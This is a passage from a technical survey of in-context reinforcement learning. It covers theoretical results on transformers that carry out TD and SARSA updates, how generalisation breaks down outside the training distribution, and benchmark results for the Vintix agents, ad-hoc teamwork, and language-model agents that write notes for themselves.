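If the current estimates are 2 for $s$ and 4 for $s'$, the reward is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the target for $s$ is 4.6. With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.5, the estimate rises from 2 to 3.3.

In *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) study a transformer in which every layer performs one round of these corrections on the prompt. They prove that its estimates approach the true values as the number of layers $L$ grows, and that its weights minimise the pretraining loss in the same limit. The remaining average TD error is at most $\gamma^L$ times the largest reward, or about 4% of that reward with $\gamma = 0.9$ and the 30 layers used in their experiments. After they trained the network on 20,000 random tasks, its weights were close to the predicted ones. This was true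 even when they used complete observed returns instead of TD targets, so the TD algorithm in the network was not merely a copy of the one used to train it.

The proofs rest on strong assumptions. The prompt must list every state with its exact expected successor, which no agent could collect from a few episodes. The network must also use linear attention. A transformer uses attention to weigh and combine the entries of its prompt, and the linear version omits the softmax function that normally makes the weights positive and sum to one.

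Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, remove the second assumption. With ordinary softmax attention, one layer can perform the update

$$v_{l+1}(s) = v_l(s) + \sum_{k=1}^{n} K(s_{k-1}, s) \left[ r_k + \gamma v_l(s_k) - v_l(s_{k-1}) \right]$$

where $K(s_{k-1}, s)$ is the attention weight that links state $s$ to an earlier state in the prompt. Similar states thus share their corrections. But the proof that the estimates converge requires each state to put more than $(1+\gamma)/2$ of its long-run attention on visits to itself. For $\gamma = 0.9$, this is over 95%, which leaves little room for sharing. The prompt must also visit every state. A self-collected prompt from an agent that keeps searching the same few squares would break this condition.

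How much information states should share depends on the task. In *One for All*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) built attention weights by hand, using the similarity measure $\exp(x \cdot y / \delta)$ between states $x$ and $y$, and trained only a scaling factor for the updates. They tested this network on robotic tasks from Meta-World, using only states early in each episode because the values changed too abruptly over the rest. Networks trained in one domain transferred well among four domains that involved placing or sliding objects, but failed in a fifth, where the robot presses a button. That domain needed a very different value of $\delta$, so the network's fixed similarity measure was wrong for it. A general procedure can depend on such assumptions about its tasks even if it contains no list of them.

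### From estimating values to improving a policy

An agent that only estimates values does not yet act better. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, extend the theory to SARSA, which applies TD learning to the values of actions, and to actor–critic methods, which adjust a policy and a value estimate together. For SARSA, they write the value of an action as $w \cdot \phi(s, a)$, where $\phi$ is a list of features and $w$ a list of parameters. Their agent then works in a loop:

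1. Act for 20 steps, mostly choosing the action with the highest estimated value and sometimes a random one.
2. Put these steps and the current $w$ in the prompt.
3. Let a single layer of linear attention output a new $w$, and repeat from step 1.

The network's weights stay fixed while the agent collects its own data. Liang and Lai train the network to reproduce the updates of the SARSA algorithm. They prove that training converges exponentially fast to a correct solution if it starts close enough to one.

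This theorem also gives a precise meaning to sufficient breadth. The training tasks must vary in every direction that the update uses. For example, if $\tilde{w}$ is the parameter list with a 1 added at the front, then every direction $u$ of length 1 must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ (u \cdot \tilde{w})^2 \right] \ge \kappa > 0$$

The transition data must meet similar conditions. If one feature were zero in all the training tasks, nothing in training would determine how the network should handle it. The conditions don't require a minimum number of tasks, but if variation is weak in any direction, the starting weights must be closer to a solution. If all the variation in the least varied direction falls to a quarter, the distance from a solution at which the guarantee holds can shrink by half.

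In experiments with 5,000 random MDPs of nine states and four actions, the weights took the predicted form. On 100 new MDPs, the network closely tracked SARSA and approached the optimal return as closely as SARSA did. It also solved a cliff-walking task unlike its training tasks. These are small problems with $\gamma = 0.5$, where a reward five steps away is discounted to only 3% of its value. A version with one head of softmax attention, which is closer to the transformers people use, did not match SARSA. Since the network imitates a given algorithm, as AD does, this is evidence that general procedures can be learned from direct examples, but DPT is shown only optimal actions and would have to discover such a procedure by itself.

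### Where the learned procedure breaks down

Even a network that seems to have learned a general method may apply it only within its training range. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained transformers to fit noise-free polynomials with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1. The prompt contained enough examples to determine the polynomial exactly. They then drew the test coefficients from a wider range, between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$, and kept the inputs between −1 and 1. The table gives the mean squared error on straight lines for the transformers and for a model that always answers 0.

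| $\sigma$ | Transformer | Retrained without final normalisation | Kernel regression | Always answering 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 | 0.000004 | 0.00002 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.00009 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.0002 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 4.29 | 5.11 | 0.0007 | 11 |
| 10 | 27.06 | 35.98 | 0.002 | 44 |

Ordinary least squares makes no error on any of these lines. The transformer is nearly perfect at $\sigma = 1$, but at $\sigma = 10$ it loses most of its advantage over always answering 0. Widening the range of the inputs also caused sharp failures. Longer training, a broader training range and rescaling each prompt all changed the size of the errors but not the pattern.

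Naim and colleagues propose two causes in the architecture. The first is that transformers normally rescale their internal numbers just before producing the output. This limits how large the output can be, so beyond some point the predictions stay at fixed values regardless of the examples. But a network retrained without this step failed in much the same way, as the table shows. The second proposed cause is that attention narrows. When the query input was far outside the training range, the first layer's attention was about as concentrated as if it used only 1.8 entries of the prompt. Flattening the attention, either after training or throughout it, did not fix the problem either. Both mechanisms are real, but neither fully explains the failure.

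These failures don't contradict the regression thresholds. Raventós and colleagues tested on vectors of typical training size, and Goddard and colleagues found that networks trained with enough variety also handled vectors shorter than those in training. The failures begin when quantities grow beyond the training range. For an in-context agent, the obvious analogue is a task whose rewards are several times larger than any in pretraining. A limit on the output probably matters less for DPT, which only has to rank the actions, than for a model that predicts total future reward, but narrowed attention could hurt both.

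### What breadth costs

A prior's probabilities sum to one, so giving more weight to unusual tasks leaves less for the usual ones. This often slows the agent only slightly on the usual tasks. If designers cut a family's share of pretraining from 99% to 50%, the agent needs only about 0.7 nats more evidence to identify it, which is half a pull in the two-family example. But with a prior spread evenly over 1,000 families, the agent needs 6.9 nats to identify each one, while a narrow agent needs almost none. In Goddard and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on narrow regions beat least squares when the prompt was short, because their training had already narrowed the range of likely answers. Networks trained on broad regions behaved much like least squares and lacked this advantage. For a news site whose readers leave after a few headlines, the slower start could outweigh any gain in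 robustness.

Azizian and Hasan studied how the shape of the pretraining distribution affects this trade-off. A heavy-tailed distribution gives more weight to extreme tasks. For a task ten standard deviations from the centre, $\log 1/\pi(\theta^*)$ is about 51 nats under a normal distribution and 10 nats under a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance. For a task one or two standard deviations from the centre, it is 0.4 to 0.8 nats higher under the t-distribution.

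That looks like a bargain, but it assumes unlimited pretraining tasks. With $N$ tasks, some of the extreme ones appear once or not at all, and the network learns them badly. Azizian and Hasan bound the gap between training error and error on new tasks. In the case of rare bad draws, the bound is proportional to

$$\frac{\delta^{-1/q}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails and $q$ is the highest whole-number moment of the task distribution that is finite. With three degrees of freedom, $q$ is 2, and with eleven it is 10. For $\delta = 0.01$, the numerator is 10 in the first case and 1.6 in the second. If nothing else in the bound changed, the heavier tail would take about 40 times as many tasks to offset.

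Their experiments agree with both halves of the theory. In linear regression with unlimited tasks, networks pretrained on light tails did best under small shifts, and those pretrained on heavy tails did best under large ones. With few pretraining tasks, the advantage of heavy tails disappeared. Another experiment used random processes whose past influences their future. When that influence was strong, cutting the number of tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error, but when it was weak, the error barely changed. An agent's history also has strong dependence, because each action depends on everything before it. Reinforcement learning may therefore need more tasks than regression to be equally reliable.

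### Choosing the hard tasks on purpose

Heavy tails add extreme tasks whether or not the agent has trouble with them. Designers can instead look for tasks on which the current agent does badly and add those. One way to state the aim is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathrm{Reg}_\tau(\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of tasks that an adversary may choose from and $\mathrm{Reg}_\tau(\theta)$ is the agent's regret in task $\tau$. *Efficiently Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Generalization and Adaptation* (2025) brings adversarial variation to the training environments, much as AT-DPT brings it to the rewards in the prompt.

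The bandit in which arm 1 always pays 0.5 shows why this can work. If task B, where arm 2 is better, makes up a share $p$ of pretraining, the ideal agent's long-run regret is $0.5\,(1/p - 1)$ in task B and 0.5 in task A. At the original $p = 0.02$, the regret is far higher in B, so an adversary adds examples of B until $p = 0.5$, where the regret is 0.5 in both tasks. Over a long run, this also lowers the agent's average regret on the original mixture, where only 2% of tasks are B, from 0.98 to 0.5, because the original prior made it explore too little. Here too, the best pretraining distribution differs from the test distribution.

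In practice, adversaries need limits. If they can add unlimited noise to the rewards, they will produce tasks that no agent could learn, and training on those tasks is useless. An adversary also searches only the variations its designers allow. One that can move the goal in Dark Room may find every difficult goal position, but it will never produce a room with obstacles.

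## How well do large agents handle tasks they were not trained on?

Most experiments on breadth so far have used small networks and closely related training tasks. Two projects trained larger agents on problems as different as robotic manipulation and heating control. Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025) trained *Vintix*, a transformer with 300 million parameters, on 87 tasks from four domains. Its successor, Vintix II, has three times as many parameters and was trained on 709.7 million timesteps of data from 209 tasks in ten domains.

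### Vintix: new physics and new tasks

Vintix uses AD, with training histories made by noise distillation. All its tests used self-collected prompts.

Polubarov and colleagues first tested Vintix on altered versions of its training tasks. In the MuJoCo simulator, they raised or lowered gravity by 10% and made the surrounding medium more viscous. In Industrial-Benchmark, which simulates the control of machinery such as gas turbines, a setpoint determines how the system behaves. They trained Vintix on setpoints from 0 to 75 and tested it on setpoints from 80 to 100. Vintix came close to the demonstrators' performance in both domains, although it needed more episodes to get there in MuJoCo and finished slightly lower in Industrial-Benchmark.

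Entirely new tasks were much harder. The paper describes one success and one failure in each of two domains, with scores scaled so that random behaviour is 0% and the demonstrator's performance is 100%. In Meta-World, Vintix scored 47% on unlocking a door but did no better than random at picking an object out of a bin. In Bi-DexHands, where the agent controls two robotic hands, it scored 31% on opening a door inward and did worse than random on a kettle task. Polubarov and colleagues concluded that Vintix could not yet handle significantly new tasks. They noted that earlier studies had used far more training tasks even for toy problems.

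### Vintix II, domain by domain

Vintix II replaces AD with DPT and has 46 held-out tasks. Polubarov and colleagues again score each task as

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{agent's return} - \text{random return}}{\text{demonstrator's return} - \text{random return}}$$

Its best-known results are its average scores on held-out tasks: 102% in MetaDrive, 78% in CityLearn, 92% in SinerGym and 100% in ControlGym. Before each task, the agent received a prompt with 2,500 steps of a demonstrator performing it. Polubarov and colleagues also ran every task with self-collected prompts. The table gives the median task score in each domain, with the lowest and highest in brackets. The medians can differ from the published averages, which leave out the top and bottom quarter of the scores.

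| Domain | What is new in the held-out tasks | Tasks | Self-collected prompt | Demonstrator prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | Manipulation tasks for a robot arm | 5 | 10% (0 to 60) | 90% (0 to 100) |
| Bi-DexHands | Manipulation tasks for two hands | 5 | −45% (−130 to 30) | 5% (−120 to 30) |
| Kinetix | Physics puzzles in two dimensions | 6 | 25% (0 to 100) | 30% (−10 to 100) |
| HumEnv | Poses and movements of a humanoid | 3 | 10% (0 to 20) | 10% (0 to 20) |
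| Industrial-Benchmark | Higher setpoints | 5 | 100% (all 100) | 100% (80 to 100) |
| SinerGym | Weather, for heating and cooling familiar buildings | 11 | 90% (−10 to 120) | 100% (70 to 120) |
| MetaDrive | Road layouts | 4 | 100% (90 to 100) | 100% (70 to 110) |
| CityLearn | Months, for managing the energy of the same buildings | 4 | 80% (all 80) | 80% (all 80) |
| ControlGym | Physical systems to stabilise | 3 | 100% (−450 to 100) | 100% (all 100) |

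The tests in the tenth domain, MuJoCo, change the physics of 11 training tasks and are not counted among the 46. Using prompts it collected itself, the agent scored about 100% on ten of the modified tasks and 80% on the other.

The results depend heavily on how new the task is. The 27 tasks in the last five rows mostly vary something familiar, such as the weather. With self-collected prompts, the agent scored at least 80% on 22 of them. The 19 tasks in the first four rows require new behaviour, and the agent reached 80% on only one, an arm-control task in Kinetix. One of the five Bi-DexHands tasks could not run because no training task had inputs and outputs of the same size. Polubarov and colleagues counted it as 0%, but the table's median excludes it.

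More than doubling the number of training tasks did not clearly help with new behaviour when the agent collected its own data. On the four tasks that the first paper described, Vintix II scored 20% at unlocking the door, 0% at bin picking, 30% at opening the door inward and −100% with the kettle. The Meta-World scores are not exactly comparable, because Vintix II was tested more strictly, with the goal kept in one place for the whole run. The two agents also differ in training method and size, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the number of training tasks.

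Vintix II may have had too little training data for its size. It was trained on less than one timestep per parameter, whereas Polubarov and colleagues cite a recommended ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter for language models.

An agent's score can round to 100% even when it performs much worse than the demonstrator. In ControlGym's held-out aircraft task, the demonstrator's cost is 0.5 and the random policy's is 67,000, so an agent with a cost of 300 would have a score that rounds to 100%.

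### What a demonstration adds

In Meta-World, demonstrations raised the score on three of the five held-out tasks, from 10% to 100% for inserting an object into a hole, from 20% to 90% for unlocking a door, and from 60% to 100% for locking a door. The network could therefore perform these tasks, but the agent couldn't collect the necessary data itself. The scores for bin picking and closing a box were 0% with or without demonstrations.

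This gap also appears on training tasks, so unfamiliar tasks cannot fully explain it. With prompts it collected itself, the agent scored 20% or less on nine of the 45 Meta-World training tasks, although the goal positions were new, compared with about 100% on all 45 when it was given demonstrations. An agent that never gets a peg into its hole has only failures in its prompt, whereas many of its training prompts, which were made by noise distillation, included successes.

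Among the held-out tasks, a demonstration helped most on a ControlGym task governed by the Schrödinger equation, raising the score from −450% to 100%. When the agent started from an empty prompt and had only its own data to learn from, it incurred about 5.5 times the cost of a random policy.

A demonstration also shows the agent which actions to take, so the agent can succeed by imitation without learning anything from rewards. Polubarov and colleagues describe the ability as in-context imitation. Their tests with demonstrator prompts vary how much data the agent receives, but none changes the rewards while keeping the actions the same. Such a test would distinguish imitation from learning from rewards.

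### Does the agent need its prompt?

A high score on a held-out task could also come from one policy that works on every task of that kind. In Kinetix, ControlGym, MuJoCo and MetaDrive, Vintix II performed nearly as well as the demonstrators in its first episode on the training tasks, when its prompt still contained little. Polubarov and colleagues also varied the length of the demonstrator prompt from 500 to 4,000 steps. Scores on held-out tasks rose with longer prompts in Meta-World, Industrial-Benchmark and SinerGym, but stayed about the same in the other domains.

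The architecture explains part of this. Vintix II has a separate encoder for each group of tasks whose states and actions have the same structure. Seven of the 11 MuJoCo tasks have a combination of state and action sizes that no other MuJoCo task shares, so for those tasks the choice of encoder already identifies the robot.

The MuJoCo scores under changed physics are especially weak evidence of adaptation, because the demonstrators seem not to have been trained on the changed physics either. The demonstrator for balancing a pendulum earns 1,000 under normal physics but only 222 under changed physics, which suggests that Polubarov and colleagues reused the original policy. If so, an agent that ignored its prompt and copied that policy exactly would score 100%.

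Another test kept the agent's current state fixed, varied the prompt from 0 to 500 steps of demonstrator data, and sampled 100 actions at each prompt length. The sampled actions became more alike as the prompt grew, which shows that the prompt affects the output. Posterior sampling would produce this pattern, but an agent that copies demonstrations would also become more consistent as it saw more of them. The rise from 10% to 100% on the insertion task is stronger evidence that the prompt matters, at least in Meta-World.

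### When the current state gives the answer away

An agent may not need its history even when a task's dynamics change. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grid where a hidden wind pushes the agent towards one wall. After a while, the agent's position shows which way the wind blows, and a network without memory can learn to use that information.

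They measure how much is left for the history to add. Let $T_\tau(\cdot \mid s,a)$ be the true distribution of the next state in task $\tau$, and let $\bar{T}(\cdot \mid s,a)$ be the best prediction from the current state and action alone. The predictive headroom is the average gap between the two:

$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau, s, a}\left[ D_{KL}\big( T_\tau(\cdot \mid s,a) \,\|\, \bar{T}(\cdot \mid s,a) \big) \right]$$

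The divergence $D_{KL}$ is 0 if the two distributions are the same. Smirnov and colleagues ran 5,000 episodes of random actions in each of three environments: the windy grid, a grid in which actions fail with an unknown probability, and a moving point pulled toward one of four hidden corners. The table compares the headroom, in nats, with two reference values that don't account for the information a state gives about the task.

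| Environment | Fixed reference states, all tasks equally plausible | Visited states, all tasks equally plausible | Visited states, using what each state reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Failing actions | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Hidden attractor | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

In the windy grid, revealing the wind would raise the probability given to the actual next state by a typical factor of only 1.08, because the agent's position already provides some information about the wind. Without that information, the factor would be 1.86. The possible gain is also small when actions can fail, but this is because even knowing the exact failure probability hardly improves any single prediction.

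In the windy grid, moving the agent to a random position and direction every ten steps removed much of the evidence, and the headroom rose from 0.078 to 0.411. Moving it every two steps raised the headroom to 0.723. With the hidden attractor, resetting only the position raised the headroom from 0.112 to 0.143, while resetting the velocity as well raised it to 0.473. Most of the evidence had therefore remained in the velocity, although the resets also changed which states the agent visited.

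The robots in MuJoCo also observe their own velocities, which gravity and viscosity affect, so Vintix and Vintix II may have a similar clue. But Smirnov and colleagues did not test those agents or train any policies, and a small gain in predicting the next state might still matter for choosing an action. Their measure also leaves out rewards. In Dark Room, the agent can't infer the goal's location from its own coordinates, so it does need its history.

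### New teammates and new kitchens

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a task where the hidden part is a teammate's policy. The agent and its teammate are cooks who share a kitchen in the video game OvercookedV2. Each sees only a small area, the requested recipe changes after every correct delivery, and wrong deliveries reduce the score. The teammate's policy never changes during a test, so an agent could in principle learn from its history how to work with that teammate.

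Jing and colleagues trained AD and DPT with 80 teammates that had been trained by reinforcement learning. The test teammates follow hand-written rules and belong to four families, ranging from one that contributes almost nothing alone to one that can often complete orders without help. The first track uses these teammates in six familiar kitchens, and the second uses them in two new ones. Because the second track changes both the teammate and the layout, it cannot show the effect of the layout alone. The table gives rewards averaged over the four families.

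| Kitchen | AD | DPT | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four familiar kitchens, average | 12.8 | 12.8 | 11.0 |
| Familiar kitchen "demo wide" | 5.5 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| Familiar kitchen "test wide" | −7.9 | −15.9 | 0.0 |
| New kitchen "asymm adv right" | 4.4 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| New kitchen "cramped down" | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4.3 |

Over all six familiar kitchens, AD averaged 8.1, DPT 7.4 and random actions 7.4. But in the four kitchens in the first row, it is hard to tell a good agent from a useless one by its score. With the most capable teammates, AD and DPT scored 40 there and a random agent scored 35 to 40, so the teammate evidently earned most of the reward. Both methods clearly helped in "demo wide", but their low scores in "test wide" pulled down their overall averages. A random agent probably scores 0 in "test wide" because it almost never delivers a dish, right or wrong, whereas the trained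 agents deliver the wrong dishes and are penalized.

In "cramped down", the most capable teammates earned 17.9 when paired with a random agent but only 3.3 with AD and 2.3 with DPT. AD and DPT had trained in a differently arranged version of this kitchen and may have kept getting in their teammates' way.

Rewards stayed flat over 100 episodes in almost every setting. The agents often earned little or lost points, so the flat curves mean that they failed to adapt, whereas a flat curve in Vintix II could mean that the agent already knew what to do. Lengthening the prompt from 250 to 2,000 steps made no consistent difference. Larger networks with longer training brought modest gains in the familiar kitchens and limited gains in the new ones, but rewards still didn't rise from episode to episode. An agent trained offline to maximise reward rather than predict actions did about as well as AD and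 DPT with new teammates and stayed weak in the new kitchens.

Adding the teammate's actions to the prompt raised AD's average in "test wide" from −7.9 to −3.6 and DPT's from −15.9 to −11.8, but it did not help consistently elsewhere. The main comparison has no agent trained specifically for each test teammate, so it doesn't show how much reward was available. With the least helpful teammates, even a perfect partner might have earned little.

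### Language models that write notes for themselves

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, used reinforcement learning to train language-model agents to compress their history into text between tasks. The model solves a series of tasks in one environment. After each task, it writes or revises a short note that becomes part of its prompt for the next one. Its weights stay fixed in deployment, as in other in-context agents.

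The training method rewards an attempt for what it makes possible later. If a series has $n$ tasks and $r_{i,j}$ is the reward for task $j$ in run $i$, the return and the advantage at task $k$ are

$$G_{i,k} = \frac{1}{n-k+1} \sum_{j=k}^{n} r_{i,j}, \qquad A_{i,k} = G_{i,k} - \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i'=1}^{m} G_{i',k}$$

where $m$ is the number of runs on the same series. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose one run fails its first task but learns enough to solve the next three, while another solves the first by luck and fails the rest. Their returns at the first task are 0.75 and 0.25, so training favours the run that failed at first. A note earns its return from the tasks that follow it.

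One environment was a variant of Frozen Lake, a game where the player crosses a grid without falling into holes. Chen, Shi and colleagues replaced the four directions with neutral labels and shuffled their meanings for each new environment. There are 24 possible assignments, and an agent can identify the right one from three different moves that each change the player's position. But a single wrong move can end the game, so even a perfect agent will often fail its first task.

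Training Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on series of four tasks raised its success rate from 18% to 45% on the first task and from 28% to 76% on the fourth. The model's gain between the first task and the fourth therefore grew from 10 percentage points to 31. The improvement also carried over to larger maps and to series of eight tasks.

Transfer to other domains is harder to interpret. The model trained only on Frozen Lake also improved at a crafting game with hidden recipes and at simulated work in a computer terminal. In a series of different terminal tasks, however, its later attempts were no better than its first. Chen and colleagues think this is probably because the tasks had too little in common for notes from one to help with another. The overall improvement at terminal work must therefore have come from better work within each task. When the model tried the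 same terminal task repeatedly, its later attempts improved.

A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, was then trained on three scientific and engineering problems: inferring a physical equation from data, controlling an unknown system, and finding low-cost routes across a map with hidden costs. The trained model clearly outperformed the newer Qwen3.8-27B and came close to the much stronger Qwen3.8-Max. The test environments were new, but they posed the same three kinds of problem as the training. The models were also limited in how much they could reason before answering.

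The untrained 27-billion-parameter model did worse on later route-finding tasks than on the first. By then its prompt included its own note and the costs it had uncovered, which should have helped but made its choices worse. Training on self-written notes reversed this, much as mixed training did for transformers that learned from their own histories.

### When one answer is right too often

Depending on the mix of training tasks, an agent can learn to ignore its prompt. Chen and colleagues prove this in a bandit with two actions. The rewards are (0.6, 0.4) with probability $\rho$ and (0.4, 0.6) otherwise, and the context lists both before each choice. The agent only has to pick the action with the larger reward, so it has nothing to explore.

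Their policy has four parameters and learns by REINFORCE, a basic method that makes rewarded actions more likely. Its behaviour depends on two quantities. One is a fixed preference $p$ for the first action, and the other is a sensitivity $d$ to the context:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{action 1})}{P(\text{action 2})} = \begin{cases} p + d & \text{if the rewards are } (0.6,\, 0.4) \\ p - d & \text{if the rewards are } (0.4,\, 0.6) \end{cases}$$

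A good policy has a large $d$ and a small $p$. Training starts with both at 0, and it follows from the paper's equations that their initial rates of growth are

$$\dot{p} = 0.125\,(2\rho - 1), \qquad \dot{d} = 0.001$$

If the contexts are balanced, $\rho$ is 0.5 and no preference develops. If the first action is right in 90% of cases, the preference initially grows 100 times as fast as the sensitivity, because the two contexts look similar and always choosing the first action already earns most of the reward. The policy soon picks that action in both contexts.

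With unlimited training and no limit on the parameters, sensitivity to the context eventually determines the policy's choices. Chen and colleagues therefore add a penalty on large parameters to represent a network's limited capacity. With a small penalty, the balanced policy chooses correctly about 93% of the time in both contexts. When $\rho$ is 0.7 or more, training produces a policy that strongly favours the first action in both contexts. At 0.7, the equations imply that this policy chooses correctly less than 1% of the time in the rarer context. A test set made up mostly of that context would reveal this failure, which the average training reward hides.

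This differs from the wrong prior of an ideal DPT, which clear evidence can overcome. Here the prompt explicitly contains the answer, and the policy still does not act on it. This is partly due to how REINFORCE learns. If the policy picks the right action with probability $P$ in some context, the correction is proportional to $P(1-P)$, which is tiny when the policy almost never picks that action. DPT's training labels give the right action whether or not the model would have chosen it, so the correction is proportional to $1-P$, which is 200 times as strong at $P = 0.005$.

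The proof covers a very small policy that doesn't have to collect any data, so it does not establish how often the same thing happens in language models. The result is consistent with an experiment by Laskin and colleagues in which RL², which also learns by reinforcement learning, failed when they reversed which arms were usually good.
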